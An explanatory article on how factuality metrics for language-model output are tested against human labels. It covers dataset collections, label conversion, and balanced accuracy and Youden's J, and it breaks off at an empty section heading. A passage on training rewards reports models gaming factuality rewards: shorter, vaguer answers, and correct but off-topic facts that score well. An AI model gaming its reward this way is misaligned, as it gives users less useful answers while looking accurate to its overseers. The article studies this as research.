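# How Factuality Metrics Are Tested Against Human Labels Across Many Datasets

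## What does it mean to test a factuality metric against human labels?

A factuality metric is a computer program that judges whether a source document supports what a piece of text states. Such programs are needed because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often add things that their sources do not contain. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard from October 2026 that tests how faithfully models summarise a given document. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated in 6.5 to 19.2 percent of their summaries. A factuality metric produced those percentages, so they are reliable only if the metric is.

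Researchers usually test a factuality metric on texts that people have already labeled. They run the metric on those texts and count how often it agrees with the human labels. This is called meta-evaluation because the metric being evaluated is itself an evaluation tool.

### Consistency with a source

People and metrics both try to judge factual consistency. A text is factually consistent with a source document if the document supports every factual statement in the text. This definition does not cover opinions or small talk. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), which compares metrics on 11 labelled datasets, gives an example of an inconsistent summary of a news item on the death of Phyllis Schlafly, a US conservative activist. The source gives her age at death as 92 but the summary gives it as 87, and that one error makes the whole summary inconsistent, although the rest of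 it is right.

Schlafly's real age doesn't affect the verdict. Suppose a source says Google was founded in 2001 and a model answers 1998. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) points out that this answer is true but inconsistent with its source. A faithful summary of a false article is consistent, so a consistent answer is only as reliable as its source. Honovich and colleagues defend leaving out real-world truth because it depends partly on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever judges it, and excluding it makes the task better defined.

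Researchers use the word "factuality" in different ways. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "factuality" for truth in the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with a source, while Honovich and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. Programs that measure only consistency with a source are still called "factuality metrics".

People can also disagree about what counts as support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) distinguishes summaries that misrepresent the document from summaries that add material from elsewhere. Both are inconsistent in the sense used here. The paper exempts paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. But AWS, in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, describes a commercial check whose basic version marks a response down even for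 reasonable inferences.

### Kinds of metric

The oldest metrics count the words or short phrases that a text shares with its source. They take little compute but are weak at judging factuality. *TRUE* includes a pair of sentences in which the source says Tommy Lee produced the tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums, and the other sentence swaps their roles. Almost every word still matches, so counting shared words does little to reveal the error.

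Entailment models estimate the probability that the claim follows from the document. Some versions split the claim and the document into sentences, find the best match in the document for each sentence of the claim, and average the results. A single error can then have little effect on the score if the claim's other sentences are correct.

Question-answering metrics generate questions whose answers appear in the claim, answer them using the document, and compare the two sets of answers. For a question about Schlafly's age at death, the summary gives 87 and the article gives 92, so the mismatch would lower the score.

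Small fine-tuned checkers are models that developers train specifically to check factuality. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained one with 770 million parameters, partly on examples they generated with GPT-4. It came close to GPT-4 in agreement with human labels. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4 at the time.

An LLM judge, finally, is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that asks whether the document supports the claim.

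Word-overlap, entailment and question-answering metrics and fine-tuned checkers all return a score, usually from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning better support. An LLM judge typically returns only yes or no. This distinction has become less clear since several companies released "decision models" in 2026, which answer a closed question with a probability. By November, these models held the top five places on the leaderboard of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 labelled datasets. The difference matters for testing because researchers can choose any threshold above which a score counts as "supported", but they can't adjust the threshold behind a yes-or-no answer.

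### One test from start to finish

In the Schlafly example, the article is the document and the summary is the claim, the text to check. A human annotator compares the two and labels the claim "inconsistent". The metric gives the same pair a score, say 0.81 (an invented figure). The tester has already set a threshold of 0.5, and any score above it counts as "consistent". The metric's verdict is therefore "consistent", which is an error because it disagrees with the human label.

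Real claims are often harder to check. Tang and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control and that experts disagree. The sentence contains four facts. In the source interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one, so the document supports three of the four facts and the sentence as a whole is inconsistent. Long sources are also difficult because some metrics can read only part of a document at a time. The usual rule is then to score each part and keep the highest score, which works badly for claims that draw on widely separated passages.

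A tester learns very little from one claim, so this hypothetical example uses ten, including Schlafly's summary. Annotators labelled six of them consistent, and the metric scores those six 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.35. It scores the four inconsistent claims 0.81, 0.44, 0.20 and 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 sorts the ten claims as follows.

| Human label | Metric's verdict: consistent | Metric's verdict: inconsistent | Total |
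|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Consistent | 5 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 6 |
| Inconsistent | 1 (false positive) | 3 (true negatives) | 4 |

"Positive" here means consistent, so a false positive is an error the metric missed, and a false negative is a false alarm. This is the reverse of medical tests and fraud detection, where a positive result signals a problem.

Three numbers follow from the table:

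- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of consistent claims that the metric accepts: 5/6, or 83 percent.
- The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of inconsistent claims that it rejects: 3/4, or 75 percent.
- The class balance is the share of consistent claims in the dataset: 6/10, or 60 percent.

Many leaderboards report only the mean of TPR and TNR, called balanced accuracy. Both rates depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the same metric would reject all four inconsistent claims, including Schlafly's summary, but also three of the six consistent ones.

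TPR is calculated only from consistent claims and TNR only from inconsistent ones, so adding more claims of either kind, no easier or harder than the rest, should leave both rates roughly unchanged. But the share of rejected claims that are false alarms can change a great deal. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the checker they tested, report a TPR of 84.9 percent and a TNR of 90.8 percent on RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact. About 92 percent of its 16,371 test claims are consistent. At those rates, the checker would wrongly reject about 2,280 consistent claims and correctly reject about 1,150 inconsistent ones, so about two in every three rejections would be false alarms. With equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent claims, the same rates would make only about one rejection in seven a false alarm.

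### Validation and test splits

The developer of a factuality metric has to choose the wording of a prompt, an underlying model and often a threshold. If the developer makes these choices using the same claims that determine the final score, that score will tend to be too high, because some of the choices will fit quirks of those claims. Benchmarks therefore divide their data into a validation (or development) split, which developers use to make their choices, and a test split, which they keep for the final measurement.

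Tang and colleagues split four of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact themselves, randomly dividing each into equal halves for tuning and testing. They kept all responses to the same query in the same half, because otherwise a developer could have tuned a metric on one answer to a question and tested it on a nearly identical one.

Hobbs and Hinson describe an unusually strict version of the procedure. They used 7,086 of the 30,420 development claims to build their system, froze it, and ran it once on the 29,320 test claims. Balanced accuracy was 80.07 percent on the development batches used to build it, 79.26 percent on a fresh development batch, and 79.51 percent on the test split. Tuning seems to have inflated the system's score by less than a point. However, a separate test split doesn't prevent inflated scores if a model saw the test labels during training. Hobbs and Hinson accept that they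 cannot rule this out for the commercial models in their system, because the labels are public.

### What depends on the test

Metrics now do three jobs that people once did or that nobody did at all, and a badly chosen metric causes trouble in each.

One use of factuality metrics is to rank language models. Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles and counts any summary that scores below 0.5 on its detector as a hallucination. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara's earlier leaderboard covered over 130 models. Errors in the detector directly affect the ranking. Godbole and Jia (2025) found in *Verify with Caution* that metrics with similar balanced accuracy could differ quite a lot on the same system, with one overestimating its error rate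 and another underestimating it.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) shows that the measure used to compare factuality metrics can change which one is selected. It compared about a dozen combinations of LLM judge and prompt with human ratings of 320 responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older prompt agreed with people most often, on 80.9 percent of responses, but the published precision and recall imply that it rejected only 10 of the 68 responses that people had marked as inconsistent. GPT-5 with the newer prompt agreed with people on 71.6 percent of responses but rejected 46 of the 68. The team used a measure that gives the consistent and inconsistent classes equal weight, and chose GPT-5 together with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rejected 33. That choice seems right, although the two judges still missed about a third and about half of the inconsistent responses, respectively, and 68 responses is a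 small sample for estimating such rates.

Metrics also filter output before a user sees it. In the AWS service, setting the threshold at 0.7 blocks every response with a lower score. A metric with a low TNR lets fabrications through to the user, while one with a low TPR withholds good answers. Hobbs and Hinson warn that when a person reviews the rejections, repeated false alarms lead that person to ignore the checker.

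The newest of the three uses for factuality metrics is supplying rewards in training. *EvidenceRL* (2026) describes a shift from human feedback to automated factuality signals. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a response earns a reward of 1 if the evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. A model can learn to exploit its metric's errors. Godbole and Jia found that metrics tend to accept inconsistent claims that reuse the source's wording and to reject consistent claims that paraphrase heavily. Training with such a metric would presumably encourage copying, though their study did not test this.

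Agreement with human labels is not enough for this last job. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that a model rewarded only for factual precision learned to write shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well did not fully solve the problem. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law, an answer that even a perfect factuality metric would have scored highly.

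### The choices behind a benchmark score

Anyone who runs such a test has to decide what counts as a correct label. In FaithBench, a dataset of summaries by recent language models, annotators could mark a statement as "benign" if it was true but absent from the article. FaithBench grouped these cases with the consistent ones, whereas Tamber and colleagues left them out. They would be inconsistent under the strict definition in *TRUE*.

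The tester must also choose which statistic to report. Plain accuracy would have ranked a different judge first in the FACTS comparison. If the statistic depends on a threshold, the tester must set that too. Tang and colleagues used the midpoint of each metric's scale for every dataset, while much earlier work tuned a separate threshold for each dataset.

Testing on several datasets also requires choosing how to average the results. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard takes the plain mean over its 11 datasets, so WiCE, a set of Wikipedia statements with their cited sources, counts as much as RAGTruth, even though WiCE has 358 test claims and RAGTruth has 16,371.

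## How are differently labelled datasets turned into one benchmark?

Teams that label text for factual errors usually do so for their own projects, with their own annotators and instructions. One team asks for a yes or no, another asks for a rating from 1 to 5, and a third has annotators mark the wrong words and name the kind of error. The datasets are small, typically up to two thousand summaries according to *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021). Developers often tested a new metric on a single task or dataset, which Honovich and colleagues criticise because it makes metrics hard to compare.

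Pooling the datasets gives a broader test, but it requires converting every label to a common format, and the conversion can change which claims count as errors.

### Four collections

In 2021 Laban and colleagues built SummaC from the six largest datasets of summaries with consistency labels. Its 10,829 summaries all come from two standard collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. XSum's summaries rephrase their articles more heavily and tend to contain more errors. Three of the six datasets had no validation and test splits, so the team put even-numbered summaries in one split and odd-numbered summaries in the other, which kept the class balance similar.

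*TRUE* followed in 2022 and went beyond summarisation. Five of its eleven datasets consist of news summaries, three of chatbot replies that should be based on a given passage, two of claims for fact verification and one of paraphrases. Only 5 percent of its 105,121 examples are summaries, while 60 percent come from a single fact-verification dataset, VitaminC. VitaminC's annotators took Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes.

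The third collection, AggreFact, returned to news summaries. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) built it from nine datasets with 9,319 summaries, grouped by the age of the system that wrote them. It kept five of SummaC's six datasets, dropped CoGenSumm, and added four others. CoGenSumm was designed as a ranking task, in which a metric should score the consistent one of two summaries of an article higher, but SummaC had used each summary as a separate example.

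By 2024, people increasingly wanted to check answers from large language models, so Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled LLM-AggreFact to test metrics on such text. From AggreFact they kept only the summaries by its newest group of systems. They added summaries of interviews and council meetings (TofuEval), steps in a model's reasoning (REVEAL), several sets of answers to questions, and the Wikipedia sentences in WiCE. The resulting benchmark has ten datasets with 12,949 test claims.

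LLM-AggreFact also leaves out some well-known datasets. It excludes HaluEval and SummEdits because they contain errors that a model was told to make, and the benchmark is meant to cover errors that models make unprompted. It excludes FActScore, a set of biographies, because the annotators might have checked a fact against a different article from the one a metric would see, which would make some labels wrong for this task. The requirement that errors come from models unprompted would also exclude most of TRUE, since about 85 percent of its examples come from FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, where people wrote the claims for the dataset or software swapped words around. WiCE is the only dataset in LLM-AggreFact with human-written claims, and those come from real Wikipedia articles.

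The eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, was added with the public leaderboard, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. It more than doubled the test split, to the 29,320 claims on which Hobbs and Hinson ran their checker. The AggreFact portion of the test split includes 175 summaries from the FRANK dataset and 119 from Wang'20, and crowd workers labelled both, according to Tang and colleagues. The leaderboard page's description of all the datasets as the work of expert annotators is therefore not quite right.

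The number of datasets in LLM-AggreFact depends partly on how its sources are divided. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists nine sources for the current version. The leaderboard has eleven datasets because AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries are separate entries, as are TofuEval's interviews and meetings. Godbole and Jia counted 14 because they also divided RAGTruth into its four parts: two sets of news summaries, one of answers to questions and one of texts written from Yelp data. These divisions matter because the leaderboard averages over datasets.

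The table gives a selection. Sizes for SummaC cover both splits, and those for LLM-AggreFact only the test split.

| Dataset | Collection | Task | Claims | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| SummEval | SummaC | News summaries | 1,700 | 90.6% |
| SummEval | TRUE | News summaries | 1,600 | 81.6% |
| XSumFaith | SummaC, TRUE | News summaries | 2,500 | 10.2% |
| Polytope | SummaC | News summaries | 1,268 | 6.6% |
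| DialFact | TRUE | Dialogue | 8,689 | 38.5% |
| VitaminC | TRUE | Fact verification | 63,054 | 49.9% |
| PAWS | TRUE | Paraphrase | 8,000 | 44.2% |
| AggreFact-CNN | LLM-AggreFact | News summaries | 558 | 90% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | LLM-AggreFact | Interview summaries | 726 | 76% |
| WiCE | LLM-AggreFact | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 31% |
| REVEAL | LLM-AggreFact | Reasoning steps | 1,710 | 23% |
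| ExpertQA | LLM-AggreFact | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 80% |
| RAGTruth | LLM-AggreFact | Mixed | 16,371 | about 92% |

The collections overlap, sometimes under different dataset names. The summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled in 2020 appear as XSumFaith in SummaC and AggreFact and as MNBM in TRUE. Wang'20 appears in TRUE as QAGS. SummEval and FRANK are in SummaC, TRUE and AggreFact, and some of their summaries are also in LLM-AggreFact. A metric that does well on all of these collections has therefore done well on some of the same data several times.

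### From votes and ratings to yes or no

In the converted data, a label of 1 means consistent and 0 means inconsistent. *SummaC*, tingofurro's code repository for that collection, includes a sample record from FRANK. The claim in it begins by saying that Natalia Moon, 23, has become a TV sensation, and is labelled 0. The record also keeps FRANK's code for the type of error, which a yes-or-no test doesn't use.

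*TRUE* turns FRANK's labels into one label per summary in two steps. Three annotators judged each sentence of a summary. *TRUE* takes the majority judgement on each sentence, then labels the summary consistent only if all its sentences are. Suppose a summary has three sentences, and the annotators accept the first by 3 votes to 0 and the second by 2 to 1 but reject the third by 2 to 1. The summary is then labelled inconsistent, even though six of the nine votes were in its favour. QAGS goes through the same two steps. XSumFaith needs only one, because its three annotators' judgements can be reduced to a majority vote on whether the whole summary is free of hallucinations.

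SummEval has ratings instead of votes. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5. TRUE uses only the expert ratings and labels a summary consistent only if all three are 5. A summary rated 5, 5 and 4 is therefore labelled inconsistent, just like one rated 1, 1 and 1. This rule is much stricter than a majority vote, which would label the summary rated 5, 5 and 4 consistent.

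Fact-verification datasets usually have three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not settle it (often called "neutral"). TRUE groups neutral claims with refuted ones, as its definition of consistency requires. Tang, Laban and Durrett treated partial support the same way in LLM-AggreFact. Five of its datasets had more than two labels, and only the highest grade, such as "fully attributable" or "completely support", became "supported". A claim with one unsupported detail therefore gets the same label as a claim that the document contradicts.

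The rule works less well for BEGIN, a dataset of chatbot replies included in TRUE. BEGIN labels hallucinated, off-topic and generic replies separately, and TRUE counts all three as inconsistent. But a generic reply may not state any fact, and TRUE's own definition excludes opinions and chit-chat, so it is unclear why such a reply is inconsistent. A metric that accepts one would be marked wrong for a judgement that seems defensible.

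### The same summaries with different labels

When two collections convert the same dataset, the results should match. For XSumFaith, SummaC and TRUE both have 2,500 summaries, of which 10.2 percent are consistent. For SummEval, however, the share of consistent summaries is 90.6 percent in SummaC and 81.6 percent in TRUE, even though SummaC describes the same rule as TRUE, which counts a summary as consistent only if every annotator gave it a 5.

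The slight difference in size between the two versions explains little of the discrepancy. SummaC has 1,700 summaries and TRUE has 1,600, the number expected from 16 systems and 100 articles. The extra hundred are probably duplicates, because AggreFact started from SummaC's version and had 1,598 summaries left after removing repeats. Even if all the extra hundred were consistent, adding them to TRUE's version would raise its share of consistent summaries only to 82.7 percent. Roughly 130 summaries must therefore be labelled consistent in SummaC and inconsistent in TRUE. Perhaps the code for one collection applied a different rule from the one in its paper, such as a majority of the experts or an average rating. Neither paper mentions the discrepancy.

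The difference of nine percentage points matters more than it seems. SummaC's version has about 160 inconsistent summaries and TRUE's has about 294, so the true-negative rate is calculated on quite different sets. The summaries they label differently are presumably borderline cases, and a metric that accepts them all as consistent will score higher on SummaC's version than on TRUE's.

Tang and colleagues deliberately changed the labels of some Polytope summaries. Polytope's annotators used eight types of error, five for accuracy and three for fluency. Laban and colleagues called a summary inconsistent if it had any of the five accuracy errors, which include additions and omissions. But a summary can leave out an article's main point without stating anything false. Tang and colleagues therefore decided that additions, omissions and duplications were unrelated to factual consistency, and relabelled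 the summaries concerned as consistent.

Not counting omissions as factual errors seems clearly right. Whether additions should count depends on whether the added material comes from the article. Under the old rule, only 6.6 percent of Polytope's summaries were consistent, or about 42 in the test split, and a metric's true-positive rate was calculated from those alone. Some of the errors that metrics appeared to miss in SummaC were probably summaries that contained nothing false.

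Annotators for PAWS judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, not whether one was consistent with the other, but TRUE uses their answers as consistency labels. The two judgments agree in the example of Tommy Lee and Michael Beinhorn, which comes from PAWS, because the sentence with the swapped roles is neither a paraphrase of its source nor consistent with it. However, a sentence stating only that Tommy Lee produced the tracks would be consistent with the source without being a paraphrase, because it omits Beinhorn.

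Honovich and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend including PAWS, arguing that its makers built it so that sentences that are not paraphrases usually contradict each other. They do not say how often this holds, so the dataset is better suited to testing whether a metric detects swapped words than to estimating its accuracy on consistency in general.

### Sentences and whole summaries

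Collections also differ in how much text a single label covers. SummaC and AggreFact label whole summaries. LLM-AggreFact mostly labels single sentences, though one of its datasets, FactCheck-GPT, labels single facts. Another, AggreFact-CNN, uses whole summaries as claims, with an average of 3.2 sentences each, because it has no sentence-level labels, as Godbole and Jia explain. A tester can combine sentence labels into a label for the summary, but cannot tell which sentence is at fault from a label that covers the whole summary.

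AggreFact-CNN's test claims average 58 words, compared with averages of 11 to 29 in the other nine original datasets. A longer claim gives a metric more to check and more chances to miss something.

The unit also affects the class balance. Godbole and Jia put the sentences in TofuEval back together and labelled a summary inconsistent if it contained any unsupported sentence. In the interview summaries, between 18.6 and 20.4 percent of each system's sentences were unsupported, but between 37.5 and 49.0 percent of its summaries were inconsistent, even though the texts and the annotators' judgements were the same. This is roughly what one would expect, because if each sentence had a 20 percent chance of an error, independently of the others, about 49 percent of three-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

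When a text is cut into sentences, one that begins with "he" or "this" may make little sense alone. Tang, Laban and Durrett tested how much this matters by having GPT-4 rewrite claims so that they made sense on their own. The rewriting changed 57 percent of the claims in LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, and 11 percent of those in REVEAL. GPT-4's average balanced accuracy as a judge stayed at 75.3 percent, and most of the smaller checkers did slightly worse. Splitting each claim into its separate facts, usually two to four, also made little difference to GPT-4, which scored 75.6 percent. The missing context therefore does not seem to distort the benchmark much, perhaps because the document usually makes clear who "he" is. The three researchers suggest that it could matter more for longer and more complex answers.

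### Duplicates

Pooling datasets brings in some summaries twice, because several teams labelled the output of the same systems. While removing these repeats from AggreFact, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that were labelled consistent in one dataset and inconsistent in another. For 98 of them, the conflict was between FRANK and XSumFaith, and for the other two it was between FRANK and SummEval. Tang's team read all 100 and decided the labels themselves.

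FRANK originally had about 1,000 summaries of XSum articles. AggreFact's final counts list none of them under FRANK, presumably because XSumFaith already contained them. If so, two teams, each using three annotators per summary, reached opposite verdicts on roughly one in ten of the summaries they both labelled.

If repeated summaries with conflicting labels had stayed in, a metric would have had to label the same summary in two different ways to get full marks. Removing repeats also prevents a summary from counting twice or appearing in both the validation and test splits. But it exposes disagreement only where two teams labelled the same text. Most summaries have labels from only one project, so nobody knows which of those labels a second team would have reversed.

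### Two labels or more

Honovich and colleagues gave several reasons for reducing every label to yes or no. Most existing datasets had no finer labels, so a more detailed scheme would have excluded them. Yes-or-no labels are also easy to apply across tasks, and they match a common use of metrics, deciding whether to discard a text. In machine translation, they noted, researchers turned to detailed error labels only after years of progress had made coarse ones insufficient. They argued that text generators in 2022 were not yet consistent enough with their sources to need such detail.

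That last argument may no longer hold. On the October 2026 leaderboard described earlier, the latest models from leading developers hallucinate in fewer than a fifth of their summaries, whereas about 90 percent of the summaries in XSumFaith were inconsistent. The two figures come from different articles and judging methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the comparison with translation now favours finer labels. The practical obstacle is still that a benchmark cannot use distinctions its annotators never made.

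When a benchmark labels summaries only as consistent or inconsistent, a metric's overall score doesn't show which types of error it catches. AggreFact sorted inconsistent summaries by type of error and measured how many of each type the metrics caught. One type was a noun phrase that misrepresents the article, for instance by naming the wrong person. Among 196 XSum summaries with only this type of error, ChatGPT with a simple yes-or-no prompt caught 83.2 percent, and QuestEval, a question-answering metric, caught 33.2 percent. Among 183 CNN/DailyMail summaries with the same type of error, QuestEval caught 62.8 percent and ChatGPT caught 56.3 percent.

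Annotators agree even less on the type of an error than on whether there is one. FRANK and XSumFaith cover the same XSum summaries, but after Tang and colleagues converted both datasets' labels to a common set of error types, the two showed very different mixes of errors. The conversion was part of the problem. For example, FRANK's category for wrong entities included both distortions of the article and material from outside it, so the team left FRANK out of the comparison by error type. They urge future annotators to use a shared set of types.

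A smaller change would be to add one label. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) separates ambiguous summaries from those that are clearly faithful or unfaithful. This label would suit a summary that two experts rate 5 and a third rates 4 because the article can be read in two ways. Under the unanimity rule for SummEval, such a summary counts as an error that every metric should catch.

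## How does balanced accuracy deal with unequal classes, and what does it hide?

AggreFact-CNN, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, has 558 test claims, about 90 percent of them consistent. A program that accepted every claim without reading it would agree with the human labels on about 502 claims. Its accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, would be about 90 percent, even though it would never find an error. On REVEAL, where 23 percent of the claims are consistent, its accuracy would be 23 percent.

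Plain accuracy is still the usual measure for yes-or-no classifiers. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) found it in about 56 percent of the relevant papers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and no other measure in as many as 25 percent. Factuality benchmarks mostly use balanced accuracy instead:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

The program that accepts everything has a TPR of 100 percent and a TNR of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent on any dataset. A program that rejects everything also gets 50 percent. A program that accepts 70 percent of claims at random gets 50 percent on average too, because it accepts 70 percent of the consistent claims and rejects 30 percent of the inconsistent ones. A score of 50 percent therefore means the program shows no skill at telling the two apart.

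In the ten-claim example that included Schlafly's summary, the TPR was 83 percent and the TNR was 75 percent, so balanced accuracy was 79 percent. Plain accuracy was 80 percent. The two measures are close because the claims were split fairly evenly, with six consistent and four inconsistent.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives two interpretations of balanced accuracy. The first is the probability that the metric correctly classifies a claim drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. The second imagines a gambler who bets one coin on each of the metric's predictions at fair odds, so that a correct bet on a rare class pays more. If 90 percent of the claims in a dataset are consistent, a correct bet on "consistent" returns 1.11 coins and a correct bet on "inconsistent" returns 10. Betting "consistent" every time breaks even, and the gambler makes a profit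 only if balanced accuracy is above 50 percent.

### Why SummaC adopted it

Laban and colleagues needed one measure for six datasets in which the share of consistent summaries ran from 6.6 to 90.6 percent. The teams that built those datasets had used different measures. CoGenSumm's ranking test requires suitable pairs of summaries, which several of the other datasets lack. Three teams had reported correlations with human annotations. A correlation needs no threshold and suits SummEval's ratings from 1 to 5, but it is an unusual way to score yes-or-no answers. The FactCC team had used F1, explained below, and balanced accuracy.

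Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because accuracy is simple to interpret and correcting it for class imbalance makes scores more uniform across datasets. The correction matters on Polytope, where rejecting every summary would have been about 93 percent accurate, while the best metric they tested had a balanced accuracy of 70.3 percent.

SummaC cites a 2010 paper by Brodersen and colleagues for balanced accuracy. According to a summary on MathWorks, *Computing the posterior balanced accuracy* (2010), the paper argues that plain accuracy is too optimistic when a biased classifier is tested on an imbalanced dataset. Brodersen's team wanted researchers to report a distribution of plausible values for balanced accuracy, but SummaC's results table gives a single figure per dataset.

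### Changing the class balance while the metric stays the same

Let p be the share of consistent claims in a dataset. Plain accuracy is then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

so it moves towards TPR as consistent claims become more common and towards TNR as they become rarer. Balanced accuracy fixes both weights at one half. Since each rate comes from one class alone, a change in p leaves balanced accuracy where it was, as long as the claims get no easier or harder.

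Precision behaves differently because it mixes the classes. It is the share of accepted claims that really are consistent:

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)]

Three other common measures also depend on p. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with consistent as the positive class and one with inconsistent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement between metric and labels exceeds the agreement expected by chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

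The table shows a hypothetical metric with a TPR of 90 percent and a TNR of 70 percent on three datasets that differ only in class balance.

| Measure | 10% consistent | 50% consistent | 90% consistent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| Precision | 25.0% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| F1 | 39.1% | 81.8% | 93.1% |
| Macro-F1 | 60.5% | 79.8% | 73.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
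| Balanced accuracy | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The metric's accuracy on each kind of claim is the same in all three columns, but its F1 ranges from 39 to 93 percent. Even the 93 percent, in the last dataset, is below the 94.7 percent that a metric would get there by accepting every claim.

Macro-F1 and kappa are harder to inflate this way, but they also change with the class balance, and both are highest when the classes are about equal in size. Opitz found that, among the standard measures, only balanced accuracy, which he calls macro recall, stays the same when the class balance changes. He also shows that the others can be given this property by reweighting the results as if both classes were equally large. Accuracy then becomes balanced accuracy, and kappa becomes 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, which is why kappa is 0.60 in the middle column.

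### Youden's J and the gap between two systems

That last quantity has its own name, Youden's J, and a longer history in medical testing:

J = TPR + TNR − 1

Youden's J is balanced accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, so the two always rank metrics in the same order.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues argue in *Balanced Accuracy*, a December 2025 position paper mostly from Meta, that J is the right basis for choosing an LLM judge. They reason that developers use a judge to compare how often different systems show some behaviour, such as violating a safety policy. They therefore want a measure that doesn't change with the class balance of the labelled test set, treats both classes alike, and stays the same when the "positive" class is swapped. F1, which ignores true negatives, meets none of these requirements.

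Their main argument is a short derivation. Suppose a share x of a system's outputs is consistent. The judge accepts a share TPR of those, and wrongly accepts a share 1 − TNR of the rest. The share it accepts overall is

y = TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x)

Now take two systems with true shares x₁ and x₂ and subtract one equation from the other. The constant terms cancel:

y₂ − y₁ = (TPR + TNR − 1) × (x₂ − x₁) = J × (x₂ − x₁)

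So the metric multiplies the true difference between two systems by J. The metric in the table has a J of 0.6. If two systems produce consistent outputs 80 and 90 percent of the time, it accepts 78 percent of the first system's outputs and 84 percent of the second's, so a true gap of ten points becomes six. A metric with a J of 0 would show no gap on average, and one with a negative J would reverse the order of the systems.

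A leaderboard score of 75 percent balanced accuracy is weaker than it looks, because it means a J of 0.5, which halves every difference. The checker that Hobbs and Hinson tested averages 79.5 percent, which gives an average J of 0.59.

Other papers use the same equation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses it to correct a measured rate, which involves dividing by J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) endorses J as the measure for selecting judges.

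### Two judges and a rare violation

Collot and colleagues illustrate the argument by comparing two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which violated a policy. "Violation" is the positive class here, the reverse of the convention for factuality metrics in the earlier sections, so TPR is the share of violations a judge catches.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 (76%) | 47 of 83 (57%) |
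| Harmless responses cleared | 784 of 917 (85%) | 848 of 917 (92%) |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1. Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call Judge A the correct choice. Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a judge that never flagged anything would be right 91.7 percent of the time and beat them both. F1 can also be arbitrary, because it depends on which class is treated as positive. If "harmless" were the positive class, Judge A's F1 would rise from 0.45 to 0.91 on the same verdicts, while its balanced accuracy would not change.

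It is less clear than the paper suggests that Judge A is better at comparing systems. The derivation describes the average result, and on average any judge with a positive J puts two systems in the right order, however much it shrinks the gap between them. A small J harms a ranking because random noise can more easily obscure a smaller gap. But the noise also differs between judges. Judge A flags 19.6 percent of the responses and Judge B flags 11.6 percent, and for shares below one half, a larger share varies more from sample to sample. Dividing each judge's J by the size of that variation gives results within 1 percent of each other.

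The order reverses in the paper's second case. Of 1,000 responses, 200 are violations. Judge A catches 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while Judge B catches 40 and raises none. Balanced accuracy puts Judge A slightly ahead, at 61 percent to 60. But Judge A would need about a third more responses than Judge B to detect the same small difference between two systems with violation rates around 20 percent, because the noise from its false alarms outweighs the benefit of its ten extra catches.

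The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between a judge's verdicts and the labels, measures this. It changes with class balance, so it is a good guide only if the labelled set has about the same balance as the systems under comparison. J is safer when that balance is unknown, and it is the right measure of how far a judge understates a gap.

### The simulation

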